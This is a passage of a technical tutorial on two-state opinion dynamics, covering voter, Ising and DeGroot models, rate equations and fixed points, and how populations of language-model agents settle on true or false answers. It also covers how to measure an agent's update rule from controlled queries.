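# Fixed points of two-state opinion dynamics: when a population of agents settles on true or false content

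## Two-state populations and what it means to settle

Opinion dynamics is the study of how individuals' views change as they influence one another. In its models, individuals are connected in a network, and each starts with a view and revises it by a stated rule after hearing from others. Physicists, sociologists, economists and computer scientists have built such models, often in isolation. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) presents more than a dozen of them in one notation.

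In the simplest models, each agent is in one of two states, such as a voter who backs one of two parties or an atom in a magnet that points up or down. When one state represents a true view and the other a false one, the models are relevant to whether a population whose members keep consulting one another will end up mostly right or mostly wrong. Anyone who relies on the population would like to know this in advance. The question has become more pressing with groups of language models that exchange messages before they answer. Fukushima (2026) points out in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* that such groups can settle on a wrong answer even when most of their members began with the right one.

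### Agents, messages and the update rule

Suppose a hundred agents are asked for the capital of Australia, and sixty answer Canberra, which is true, while forty answer Sydney, which is false. An agent is anything that holds one answer at a time and can pass it on, such as a person or a copy of a language model with its own instructions. The network specifies who can hear whom, and in this example every agent can hear every other. Now and then an agent reads a message stating the answer of another agent, drawn at random, and either keeps its own answer or changes it.

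The *update rule* is the probability that an agent holds the true answer next, given the answer it holds now and the messages it has read. Under plain copying, that probability is 1 after a message that names Canberra and 0 after one that names Sydney. A more stubborn agent might switch after only three in ten messages that contradict its answer. The *true share*, written x, is the fraction of agents that hold the true answer at a given moment, so x = 0.6 at the start. A *two-state process* is any process in which agents hold one of two answers and may switch after hearing from others.

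El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran thousands of such processes with language models. Thirty-two agents, each with its own persona, face a question with two possible answers, such as a competition mathematics problem rewritten as a choice between A and B. In each of eight rounds, every agent reads only the messages its neighbours sent in the previous round, answers again, and writes a short message giving its position and one reason for it. Some connections are friendly and others unfriendly, and each agent receives its messages sorted by the type of connection. El and colleagues fitted a logistic update rule to the observed answers. The rule adds or subtracts an amount for each neighbour's answer, adds the agent's own leaning on the question, and converts the total into a probability using an S-shaped curve.

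### Where the models come from

The voter model uses plain copying. According to Jung's *The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process* (2003), Clifford and Sudbury introduced the model in 1973, and Holley and Liggett introduced it independently in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (1975). Clifford and Sudbury were modelling competing species. Swart's *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems* (2017) explains the name with a political interpretation, in which a person becomes unsure whom to vote for at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. The merit of the opinion does not affect whether it is copied. Once everyone agrees, no one can copy a different opinion, so the process stops for good. The voter model therefore has two *absorbing states*, or states it cannot leave, which are all true and all false.

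Spin models date from 1920, when the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed that the atoms in a magnet act as small magnets that point only up or down. His student Ernst Ising solved the model in 1925 for a row of atoms, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. In Glauber dynamics, the version that changes over time, a site picks its new direction with odds that grow exponentially with the surplus of neighbours pointing that way. The odds are never zero, so sites deep inside a cluster of one kind still flip occasionally, as Swart notes, whereas in the voter model they do not. The logistic rule that El and colleagues fitted to language models resembles Glauber dynamics in this respect, because no inbox, however one-sided, makes an answer certain.

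DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, treats an opinion as a number instead of a choice. An agent that is nearly sure the answer is Canberra might hold 0.9. In every round, each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of the numbers held by the agents it listens to, and the weights never change. On a well-connected network, all the numbers approach a common value, which is a weighted average of the starting numbers that gives the most weight to the agents others listen to most. The starting numbers and the network therefore fully determine the outcome.

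In the voter model, the chance that a copying agent says Canberra next equals the fraction of agents it might copy that currently say Canberra. The *expected* answers therefore move exactly as DeGroot numbers do, but individual runs do not. If everyone weighs everyone equally and the average starts at 0.6, a DeGroot population ends with a hundred agents who all lean mildly towards Canberra, while a voter population ends unanimous, for Canberra in some runs and for Sydney in the others.

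### A rate equation for the true share

Neither the voter model nor DeGroot averaging accounts for what an agent knows independently of other agents. A language model that has just named Sydney as Australia's capital may answer Canberra when asked again, even if it has received no messages in between, and the reverse also happens. The *noisy voter model* adds such spontaneous changes to copying. Let e be the rate at which an agent holding the false answer spontaneously switches to the true one, and d the rate of the opposite switch. Let p be the rate at which true messages convert an agent holding the false answer, and q the rate at which false messages convert an agent holding the true one. If every agent reads one message per unit of time, p and q are the fractions of opposing messages that succeed.

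Four flows then change the true share. The false agents make up a share 1 − x, and they correct themselves at a total rate of e(1 − x). The true agents slip at a total rate of d·x. For a conversion to the truth a false agent has to read a true message, and since messages come from random members of the population that happens in proportion to x, which gives p·x(1 − x). Conversions to the false answer come to q·x(1 − x) in the same way. Added up:

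dx/dt = e(1 − x) − d·x + (p − q)·x(1 − x)

With e = 0.02, d = 0.01, p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the hundred agents who start at x = 0.6 produce these flows:

| Flow | Agents per unit of time |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous correction | +0.8 |
| Spontaneous error | −0.6 |
| Conversion by true messages | +7.2 |
| Conversion by false messages | −9.6 |
| Net change | −2.2 |

Most of the traffic is conversion, and most of it cancels. Only the difference p − q survives in the equation.

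Other papers describe the same process in different notation. In the noisy biased voter model of *Perturbations of the Voter Model in One-Dimension* (2016), an agent moves to the favoured state at a rate of (1 + b) times the fraction of its neighbours in that state, plus a spontaneous term. The rate of moving to the other state has the same form, but without the bonus b and with its own spontaneous term. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) starts from a similar setup for language models. One connection at a time is chosen at random, and the agent at its receiving end reads the other agent's latest answer and answers again. A rate equation describes how the shares of truthful and hallucinating agents change.

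A rate equation treats the share of agents in a given state as changing smoothly, although in a finite population it changes in jumps. A limit theorem that Swart states for processes of this type justifies using the equation for large populations. Suppose that, as the population grows, the expected change in the share comes to depend only on the share itself, and the random part of the change shrinks to zero. Then, over any fixed stretch of time, the share stays arbitrarily close to the solution of the equation with a probability that approaches 1. Here the variance of the random part is proportional to 1/N for N agents, so it shrinks as required. The equation also assumes that every agent draws messages from the whole population. Replacing the share in an agent's own neighbourhood with the overall share is exact on a fully connected network, as *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of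 the noisy voter model* (2018) points out, and an approximation on any other.

When agents act in rounds, the counterpart of the differential equation is the *mean-field map* F, which gives the expected true share after the next round from the current share, assuming that messages are independent draws from the population. If a round lasts one unit of time and the rates are small, F(x) is roughly x plus the right-hand side of the equation, so F(0.6) is about 0.578 in the example. A *fixed point* is a share that the process leaves unchanged, which means F(x) = x for rounds or dx/dt = 0 in continuous time.

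### Copying alone

If agents only copy and true and false messages are equally persuasive, then e = d = 0 and p = q. This makes the right-hand side zero for every x, so every share from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. A fixed point is *stable* if small disturbances die out and *unstable* if they grow. Here they do neither, so if five agents switch from Sydney to Canberra, the expected share stays at its new value.

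Nothing holds the share in place, so it drifts at random. For plain copying, Swart derives a variance of 2x(1 − x)/N per unit of time. If only three in ten opposing messages succeed, the variance is three tenths of that, so a population of a hundred agents at x = 0.6 typically drifts by nearly four agents in one unit of time. The share keeps drifting until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. So 0.6 is a fixed point of the equation, but no finite population stays there permanently.

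If the truth has a small edge, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, and e and d are still 0, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1·x(1 − x). This is positive for every mixed population, so the true share rises toward 1 from any mixed start. The odds x/(1 − x) grow by a factor of about 1.105 per unit of time, and a true share of 1 in 100 becomes 99 in 100 after about 92 units.

This case has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Both are absorbing, since a unanimous population has nothing else to copy, but only x = 1 is stable. Its *basin*, the set of starting shares that lead to it, is everything above 0. At x = 0, one true message from an outsider is enough to start the share rising. A population can therefore stay forever in an absorbing state that the slightest disturbance would end. Chance still matters while the true agents are few. Swart describes the biased voter model, which gives one type the same kind of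 advantage, as giving a single individual of the favoured type a positive probability of taking over the whole population, which is well short of certainty.

### Copying with spontaneous correction and error

If e and d are both positive, however small, the right-hand side of the equation equals e at x = 0, so the share rises there, and −d at x = 1, so the share falls there. Because the right-hand side is at most quadratic in x and has opposite signs at the two ends, it crosses zero exactly once between them, giving a single fixed point. The share rises below this point and falls above it, so the point is stable and its basin is the whole range from 0 to 1. The starting share affects only how long the population takes to settle.

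The table below gives the results for e = 0.02 and d = 0.01. The last column shows how long a small gap between the share and its fixed point takes to halve.

| p − q | Fixed point | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.918 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 23.1 |
| −0.02 | 0.500 | 23.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.178 | 7.3 |

If p = q, the copying terms cancel and the fixed point is e/(e + d), or two thirds. This is the share of time that an isolated agent would spend on the true answer, so copying does not change the expected share. If p − q = −0.1, the fixed point satisfies 0.1x² − 0.13x + 0.02 = 0, whose roots are 0.178 and 1.122, and only the lower is a possible share. About four fifths of these agents therefore end up saying Sydney, even though they correct themselves twice as often as they slip. If false messages persuade 32 per cent of their readers and true ones 30 per cent, the population splits evenly.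 Setting x = 0.5 in the general equation shows that the truth keeps its majority as long as 2(e − d) + (p − q) is above zero.

Unanimity is no longer absorbing when agents can also switch state at random. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) explains that at any positive switching rate, the population can reach every configuration from every other, so the two unanimous configurations are absorbing only when the rate is zero. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) finds that full agreement also stops being a fixed point when noise is added to copying rules in which the chance of adopting a state is not proportional to its share of the population.

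The argument requires both rates to be positive. If e = 0 while d stays at 0.01 and p − q = 0.1, the share has a stable fixed point at 1 − d/(p − q) = 0.9, but x = 0 is also a fixed point. It is absorbing, because nobody in an all-Sydney population would ever come up with Canberra. The uniqueness also depends on agents answering one message at a time. A logistic response to a whole inbox can make the map S-shaped, with three fixed points. The middle one is then a tipping point, so the outcome depends on the starting share.

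In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networked language models discuss a subject over many rounds and scored each message for sentiment. The agents typically reached consensus, and their disagreement decayed exponentially at a rate close to what classical network theory predicts. But they did not settle on the value that DeGroot averaging predicts. That value depended little on the starting opinions and strongly on the subject and the models' own biases. This is what we would expect if spontaneous switching keeps pulling each agent back towards its own leaning. However, sentiment was scored on a numerical scale, while the equation here describes a choice between two answers, so the result is more direct evidence against DeGroot averaging than for this equation. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports something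 similar from simulations of up to 10,000 agents that follow update rules measured on eight language models. The network's connectivity did not explain the outcome, and for four of the eight models the population confidently adopted false claims.

A unique fixed point makes the starting share unnecessary for a long-run forecast. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) takes this view of its rate equation for correct, uncertain and hallucinating agents, which has a single stable fixed point under conditions the paper describes as reasonable. The starting share still matters in short runs. With p = q and a halving time of 23 units, a population that stops after eight rounds still has nearly four fifths of its initial gap to the fixed point.

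### When the share stands still and the agents do not

At a fixed point the flows up and down are equal, but not necessarily zero. With e = 0.02, d = 0.01 and p = q = 0.3, the hundred agents reach a true share of two thirds. In each unit of time, about seven agents then switch from Sydney to Canberra and about seven switch back. An agent keeps the true answer for nine units on average and the false one for four and a half. If p = q = 0, so that agents do not influence each other, an average of less than one agent switches each way per unit of time. The fixed point is still two thirds, so an observer who sees only the true share could not tell the two populations apart.

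In a more extreme case, fifty agents all say Canberra, the other fifty all say Sydney, and each half reads only the other. If everyone copies at the same moment, the two halves swap answers every round, forever. The true share stays at 0.5, although every agent changes its answer each round. Shirzadi and colleagues describe the same alternation for agents that follow the majority of those they hear.

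Definitions of convergence differ on this point. For random update rules, Shirzadi and colleagues count a process as stabilised once it has entered a set of configurations that it cannot leave. This is a sensible test for pure copying because, except in the split network just described, the set is a single unanimous configuration. When e and d are positive, the test tells us nothing about whether the true share has settled. A hundred agents have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, each reachable from every other, so the process is inside its inescapable set from the start, whatever the true share is doing. A forecast for such a population therefore has to be about the true share.

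The communities of El and colleagues typically converged as a whole within the eight rounds, even though some of their agents changed sides repeatedly. Agents that never changed sides were the largest class in most settings, but the next largest was agents that changed sides more than twice. When run forward from the real starting opinions, the fitted rule overestimated the number of these oscillating agents but predicted the group outcomes closely. Its proportions of communities that converged, split or switched majority were off by about three percentage points on the mathematics questions and five on the political ones.

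An agent that keeps the same answer for eight rounds may still switch later. In the example with p = q = 0.3, a true agent leaves its answer at a rate of 0.11 per unit of time, so about four in ten true agents would go eight units without switching, although all of them will switch eventually. The agents in El and colleagues' communities also differ in persona and expertise, so some may never change their answer to a given question while others do. Counting switches over eight rounds cannot distinguish agents that never switch from those that just haven't switched yet.

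## Measuring how one agent responds to the others

The rates of correction, error and conversion in the examples above were invented. For a language model, a forecaster can measure the equivalent rates before running a population. The forecaster asks one copy of the model the same question thousands of times, choosing its inbox each time and carrying nothing over between queries. The forecaster can then estimate the chance of a switch from these repeated trials, rather than guessing from whether an agent happened to switch within eight rounds.

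### From prompts to an update rule

The forecaster first fixes the claim and the exact prompt, including any persona and the layout of the messages, then gathers messages arguing for each answer. *True-side* messages argue for the true answer, and *false-side* messages argue for the false one. Each query presents a random number of messages in a random mix of the two types. The forecaster must also vary which answer is labelled A and the order of the messages, because a model may favour option A regardless of what it means or give extra weight to the last thing it reads. The model replies with one letter, and the forecaster records whether it stood for the true answer.

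A logistic rule summarises the replies. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an answer with probability p. Log-odds of 0 mean 50 per cent, 1 means about 73 per cent, 2 about 88 per cent, and negative values mirror these. For an agent that reads k messages, of which l are true-side:

log-odds of the true answer = h + θ·s + u·l − v·(k − l)

The *field* h is the log-odds when the messages and the agent's present answer contribute nothing. Each true-side message adds u to the log-odds, and each false-side message subtracts v. The persistence term θ measures how strongly the agent's present answer affects the log-odds. That answer is encoded as s = ½ if it is true and s = −½ if it is false. The *coupling* c = k(u + v) is the difference in log-odds between an inbox of k true-side messages and one of k false-side messages. It measures how strongly the share of true messages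 moves the agent.

The logistic part of this form holds automatically because, as Fukushima points out, a model that must choose between two letters picks each with a probability that is exactly a logistic function of the difference between their scores. That difference may not be a simple sum over messages, so the queries have to test whether it is.

### One model, 31,824 queries

Fukushima followed this procedure with llama3.1:8b, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 17 claims from CLIMATE-FEVER, a collection of real climate claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. Each inbox held between 0 and 12 messages. One of the two prompt versions included a line stating the agent's current answer. The prompt versions, inbox sizes and message mixes made 78 combinations, with 408 queries each.

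The first three columns below show Fukushima's estimates for the prompt without that line. The last two follow from those estimates and the average field of the 17 claims, which was 0.94.

| Messages (k) | True-side weight (u) | False-side weight (v) | Log-odds at an even mix | Coupling (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 1.53 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
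| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

An agent with three true-side and two false-side messages on an average claim has log-odds of 0.94 + 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.85, so it gives the true answer about 70 per cent of the time. With one true-side message and four false-side ones, this falls to 18 per cent.

A single message loses most of its weight as the inbox fills. A true-side message has nine times as much weight alone as among twelve. The combined effect of the messages still grows, because their number rises faster than their weights shrink, and the coupling doubles between one message and twelve. The log-odds at an even mix fall to zero over the same range, because false-side messages outweigh true-side ones in all but the smallest inboxes. A forecast for agents that always read twelve messages should therefore start from a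 field near zero, even though the same agents lean towards the true answer when they read nothing.

Sixteen of the 17 claims are false, so the correct answer is nearly always to reject the claim. A model biased toward affirming whatever it reads would produce the same numbers, so they do not show that falsehood is more persuasive.

Fukushima compared several formulas for the shrinking weights by fitting them to some claims and predicting the others. Dividing every weight by 1 + 0.9k did as well as multiplying it by e^(−0.14k), and both beat constant weights. Across the 78 combinations, the fitted curve typically missed the observed rates by 5.4 percentage points with the division formula and 11.8 with constant weights. The two successful formulas give different results beyond the measured range. As an inbox grows from 12 messages to 30, the coupling rises by about 5 per cent under the division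 formula but falls by four fifths under the exponential one. Forecasts for agents that read 30 messages should therefore be based on querying the model with 30 messages.

The cause of the shrinkage is unknown. The model might respond to the proportion of messages on each side, or its attention might spread over more text. Fukushima suggests varying message length separately from the number of messages, which would help distinguish these explanations.

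The line stating the agent's current answer had a large effect. In a simpler fit, with weights that do not depend on inbox size, the persistence term was 1.91 and the field 0.20. Under this fit, an agent with no messages would give the true answer 76 per cent of the time if the line named the true answer as its current one, and 32 per cent of the time if it named the false one. When the prompt omitted the line, the same type of fit gave a field of 0.73 and weights of 0.42 for a true-side message and 0.57 for a false-side one.

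### Why some inboxes must be empty

If every query contains exactly five messages, adding 0.5 to the field, subtracting 0.1 from the true-side weight u and adding 0.1 to the false-side weight v leaves the predicted responses unchanged, because each message offsets 0.1 of the increase in the field. Such queries therefore can't show whether the model leans towards the true answer or just responds more strongly to true-side messages, however many are run. They identify only u + v and the field minus 5v.

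Varying the inbox size is not enough to solve this, because the weights shrink as the inbox grows, so each new size adds two unknown weights. For a given claim, the six sizes in the table involve thirteen unknowns (twelve weights and one field), but each size supplies only two measurable numbers, twelve in total. Queries with an empty inbox supply the thirteenth by measuring the field directly. Fukushima therefore fitted all the inbox sizes together, with a separate field for each claim anchored by its empty-inbox queries.

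### Belief as a number

A reply of A or B doesn't show how close the decision was. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar measured a graded belief by asking eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters for their confidence in a claim as a two-digit percentage. Dhayalkar then averaged the possible percentages, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Repeated readings agreed to within 0.005. A share estimated from 408 yes-or-no replies has a standard error of up to 0.025, so the graded measure needs considerably fewer replies to reach similar precision. However, it requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the makers of the largest models often withhold.

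Each exchange began with a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given one of seven confidence levels for a claim, from 5 to 95 per cent. The model then read that another participant held one of the same seven levels, and answered again. Combining these levels with 45 claims and four wordings of the peer's message gave 8,820 exchanges per model. In another 315 exchanges per model, a request to reconsider replaced the peer's message. The eight models had 73,080 exchanges in total.

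Under DeGroot averaging, the new belief has to lie between the agent's old belief and the peer's. In these exchanges it fell outside that range 22 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some of these departures are easy to explain, because the two beliefs were equal in one exchange out of seven, so any shift left the range, and because models also shifted when no peer spoke. Dhayalkar therefore also counted only the departures that ran against the model's shift without a peer, which made up 4 to 38 per cent of exchanges. Leaving the range is not always a mistake, since someone who is 70 per cent sure of a claim has good reason to become surer on learning that an independent witness is also 70 per cent sure.

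Dhayalkar also computed the weight the agent gave its peer, defined as the change in the agent's belief divided by the gap between the two beliefs. An agent that moves from 0.50 to 0.60 after hearing 0.35 has a weight of 0.10/(−0.15), or about −0.67. Averaging cannot produce a negative weight. The weight was negative in between 5 and 24 per cent of exchanges where the beliefs differed by at least 0.30. Dhayalkar describes these as active repulsion, which is too strong because the calculation does not subtract the shift that would have happened without a peer. For example, a model assigned 50 per cent confidence that water expands when it freezes will probably return towards its own, higher confidence whatever the peer says, and if the peer said 5 per cent, the calculation would count that move as repulsion.

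The logistic rule can produce either result, since a strong field can move an agent past its peer or away from it. The violations are evidence against averaging, and in particular against the idea that the starting beliefs determine the final ones. When Dhayalkar predicted the next belief of real agents in groups of twelve, the error from averaging was 1.3 to 4 times the error from a table of the measured responses.

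A two-state rule loses information. An agent that is 55 per cent sure of the true answer and one that is 95 per cent sure both count as true, although a single message supporting the false answer may be enough to change the first agent's answer. El and colleagues sampled each agent's answer five times per round and found that opinions in a community usually started weak and grew stronger as the agents talked. Recording only each agent's majority answer would miss this change in strength.

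Reducing graded beliefs to two states also changes the rule for how an agent responds to the others. If a model gives the true answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five samples is true 68 per cent of the time. If it gives the true answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority is true 84 per cent of the time. Taking a majority makes the response steeper, so a forecaster has to sample the single agent in the same way that agents in the population will be sampled.

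### Separating bias from cooperation

Agents can agree because they follow one another or because they all already prefer the same answer. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested these two influences alone. Copies of a model occupy the squares of a grid whose edges wrap around, and each holds the state "yes" or "no". One agent at a time receives the states of its four neighbours and chooses a state for itself. The agents have no claim to discuss, so their shared preference, called the field, can only be a preference for a word.

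In half the runs, De Nobili swapped the two words throughout, so that "yes" stood for the state "no" had stood for. If the agents merely followed one another, either state could win in either half. With llama3.1:8b and phi4-mini, the populations settled mostly on the same word in both halves, whichever state it represented. With mistral:7b, agreement was nearly complete in one half and only partial in the other, so the two halves were not mirror images.

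The size of each influence comes from a logistic fit to the recorded updates:

log-odds of "yes" = 2(H + J·n)

Here n is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, so it runs from −4 to 4. H measures bias and J measures cooperation. Both depend on the sampler temperature, and a higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. At the lowest temperature, llama3.1:8b had an H of about 2.8 and a J of about 0.35, the strongest cooperation of the three models. For phi4-mini, J was close to zero at every temperature.

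De Nobili concludes that bias outweighs cooperation in all three models, by a factor of eight even for llama3.1:8b. That factor compares the bias with the influence of one neighbour. Four neighbours who agree can have half as much influence as the bias, but an agent with four "no" neighbours would still choose "yes" about 94 per cent of the time. Agreement among many agents in such a population is therefore little better as evidence than repeated answers from one agent.

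### A year of argument on Twitter

Researchers cannot ask a person the same question thousands of times and clear their memory each time, so they have to infer people's update rules from records. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, used about 57 million tweets on climate change from 2022. Each week, they classed about 165,000 accounts as pro-climate or denialist by their position in the retweet network. They then fitted a kinetic Ising model, a logistic rule of the same kind as Glauber dynamics, to predict each account's side in the following week.

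The simplest version of the model contains a field and the average opinion of an account's neighbours in the retweet network. Adding persistence improved the predictions, and the best version made persistence stronger for accounts with more connections. Isolated accounts changed sides in more than 3 per cent of weeks, moderately connected ones in fewer than 0.5 per cent, and the most connected almost never. When its neighbours were evenly split, an account had a probability of about 73 per cent of keeping its opinion (log-odds of about 1). The influence of neighbours was positive all year.

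Leaving out persistence, the tendency to keep one's current opinion, made the influence of neighbours look stronger than it was. Most people's neighbours already agree with them, so someone who never changes their opinion looks like someone who keeps following their neighbours. The same error can arise in any population where like-minded agents talk mainly to each other.

The way the fit measures people limits what it can show about them. Retweets determine both an account's opinion and its neighbours' influence, so an account that starts retweeting different people changes both at once. Each opinion is calculated from a three-week window that moves forward one week at a time, so consecutive windows share two weeks of data, which alone would make opinions look persistent. Achitouv and colleagues also stress that they cannot tell whether being well connected makes people firmer or firm people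 attract connections. The comparison doesn't include a rule with persistence alone, which would be hard to beat because only 1 to 3 per cent of accounts change sides in a typical week. The results support an S-shaped response to neighbours combined with a strong tendency to keep the same opinion, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact size of either.

### Controlled queries or logs

El and colleagues also fitted their rule to logs, using the transitions of their language-model communities. They scored it by averaging its accuracy over four kinds of transition: staying with either answer and switching to either answer. A rule that always predicts no change scores 50 per cent. Theirs scored between 75 and 86 per cent when predicting one round ahead, and between 61 and 77 per cent when predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions. It also worked on types of network that were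 not in the fitting data. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored about 80 per cent one round ahead.

Logs contain the messages and personas that actually occur, in the proportions in which they occur, but no one controlled which messages each agent received. On an easy question, an agent receives many true-side messages but would have answered correctly without them, so a researcher fitting the logs can mistake the ease of the question for the influence of the messages. Fukushima reanalysed 6,400 of El and colleagues' communities and found that differences between questions accounted for 50 to 99.5 per cent of the variation in the starting true share, depending on the model. Two communities that both started with about 40 per cent true answers could move towards opposite outcomes almost every time because they faced different questions.

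Using a separate field for each question reduces this problem if the fields are accurate. El and colleagues estimated theirs from numerical summaries of the question and the persona. Their rule has no term for an agent's current answer, although Fukushima found persistence in all four models when fitting the same logs. Given the Twitter result, their couplings may be somewhat too high. The missing term may also explain why their rule produced too many agents that kept changing sides.

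Logs sometimes lack the relevant cases. In most of the random networks in El and colleagues' data, agents hear from two to four others, so the logs provide little evidence of how weights shrink in larger inboxes. De Nobili had a more severe shortage with mistral:7b, where the bias was so strong that agents were hardly ever surrounded by opponents, and the fit had to use data from neighbouring temperatures. With controlled queries, the forecaster can write as many inboxes of these kinds as the fit needs.

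Fitting a model to logs can also make measurement errors look like opinions. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted several averaging rules to the results. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion for each model and topic cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. Including loyalty to starting opinions and a preference for like-minded neighbours helped little. The pull looks like a field, which fits with what De Nobili found. But a separate program scored the opinions from the text of the messages, and a constant bias in its scores would produce the same pull. Probine and colleagues therefore describe the term as an effective component of the model that may combine several causes.

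A forecaster can estimate the field and the weights better from controlled queries than from logs, because the forecaster sets everything else in a controlled query. Logs are better for checking whether those estimates still hold once agents write their own messages.

### What changes the measured rule

The same model can follow quite different rules under different prompts. Fukushima chose the 17 claims because the model was nearly undecided about them when the prompt contained only the claim, with every field between −0.4 and 0.4. When the prompt also contained a persona and a space for messages, the fields ranged from −0.70 to 3.03. Chance explains some of that spread. With 64 queries per claim, the most that Fukushima used at the selection stage, a field near zero has a standard error of 0.25. But an error of that size is too small to explain the field of 3.03, at which the model answers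 correctly 95 per cent of the time.

Results for Llama 3.1 models differ even more between studies. In the model Probine and colleagues fitted, the neighbours' opinions made up less than 4 per cent of a Llama 3.1 agent's next opinion. With Fukushima's prompt, replacing five messages supporting the false answer with five supporting the true one raised the chance that the agent chose the true answer from about 7 to 96 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first is based on opinion scores and the second on forced choices. But differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap, since Probine and colleagues' prompts repeatedly restated each agent's initial stance.

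The wording of messages also affects where a population settles. Dhayalkar simulated large populations from the measured responses of a 3-billion-parameter model. The average belief ended at 0.30 when peers sounded certain and at 0.61 when they sounded unsure, although the starting beliefs and the rule for exchanging percentages were the same in both cases.

A field measured on one claim also may not apply to another. When Fukushima ran whole populations on four new claims, the message weights still applied, but the average field from the earlier claims was too high. Each claim in a forecast therefore needs its own field measurement, which more queries on old claims cannot replace. Measuring a field near zero to within ±0.2 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 400 queries with an empty inbox. Fukushima's uncertainty ranges come from resampling whole claims, so the relevant sample size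 for an average over claims is closer to 17 than to 31,824.

Memory is harder to handle because the rule assumes that an agent's response depends only on its current answer and latest inbox. El and colleagues and Fukushima made this roughly true by clearing the inboxes after every round. Even so, in Fukushima's populations an agent that had just switched had well over twice the odds of switching again in the next round. Lasting differences between personas could produce this pattern without any memory, if some agents are closer to undecided than others. Many working systems keep the whole conversation in the prompt, so an agent may also respond to arguments from several rounds ago or to its own record of changing sides. A single line about the agent's current answer added a persistence term of 1.9, so a full transcript could change the rule at least as much. For agents that will carry a transcript,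 the test queries have to include transcripts of realistic length, and the rule may need different weights for each stage of the conversation.

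## Testing whether the population has only one fixed point

Averaging a measured update rule over the inboxes a population would produce gives a map. Before running the map, a forecaster needs to know how many fixed points it has, because if there is only one, the starting share doesn't matter in the long run. Jain and colleagues proved a theorem that can sometimes settle this from how steeply agents respond to one another and how freely they switch.

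### From switching probabilities to a map

The theorem is about language models that are either truthful (T) or hallucinating (H), meaning that they hold the false answer. An agent with k sources answers again after seeing the latest answers of all k. Let y be the probability that an answer heard over a randomly chosen connection is true. If the sources are independent, the number of true ones follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over it gives two switching probabilities:

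- A(y) is the probability that an agent holding the false answer switches to the true one.
- B(y) is the probability that an agent holding the true answer switches to the false one.

A and B both depend on k. If y stayed fixed, the true share among agents with k sources would settle at A/(A + B), where the two flows balance. With A = 0.3 and B = 0.1, for example, this is 0.75. The formula is the same as the earlier e/(e + d), except that the rates now depend on what the other agents say.

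But y does not stay fixed, because the agents produce the answers that they hear. An agent with ten listeners contributes ten times as much to y as an agent with one. Jain and colleagues therefore weight the settled share of each group by w, the fraction of all connections that start from that group:

Φ(y) = sum over k of w · A(y)/(A(y) + B(y))

A fixed point of Φ is a value of y for which Φ(y) = y. To get the true share of the population, the forecaster averages the same settled shares again, counting every agent once. The two averages are equal if all agents have the same number of listeners.

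### Four assumptions

Let r be the fraction of an agent's sources that are true. Let Δ_H be the log-odds that an agent now holding the false answer gives the true one next, and let Δ_T be the same log-odds for an agent now holding the true answer. The incentive u stands for anything meant to improve the answers, such as extra computation, and is unrelated to the message weight u in the previous section.

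| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone influence | ∂Δ_H/∂r ≥ 0, ∂Δ_T/∂r ≥ 0 | More true sources never make a true answer less likely |
| Smoothness | S_H = max \|∂Δ_H/∂r\| and S_T = max \|∂Δ_T/∂r\| are finite | The response has a maximum steepness |
| Non-degenerate switching | η = min (A + B) > 0 | Some switching always continues |
| Incentive direction | ∂Δ_H/∂u ≥ 0, ∂Δ_T/∂u ≥ 0 | More incentive never makes a true answer less likely |

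The sum A + B measures how little an agent's present answer matters. If it doesn't matter at all, an agent has the same probability of being true next, say 0.7, whether it is true or false now. Then A = 0.7, B = 0.3 and the sum is 1. If agents hardly ever change their answers, the sum is close to 0. η is the minimum of this sum over every y and k, so it describes the case where the present answer matters most.

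### The proof

Φ is continuous in y because A and B are. Its graph starts at or above the diagonal at y = 0 and ends at or below it at y = 1, so it must meet the diagonal at a fixed point. Continuity is therefore enough to guarantee that a fixed point exists, although Jain and colleagues attribute its existence to monotone influence.

If influence is monotone, Φ also never falls as y rises. To see why, suppose each source has a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as true if its number is below y. Raising y can then turn false sources true, but never the reverse. So A can only rise and B can only fall, which means the settled share cannot fall.

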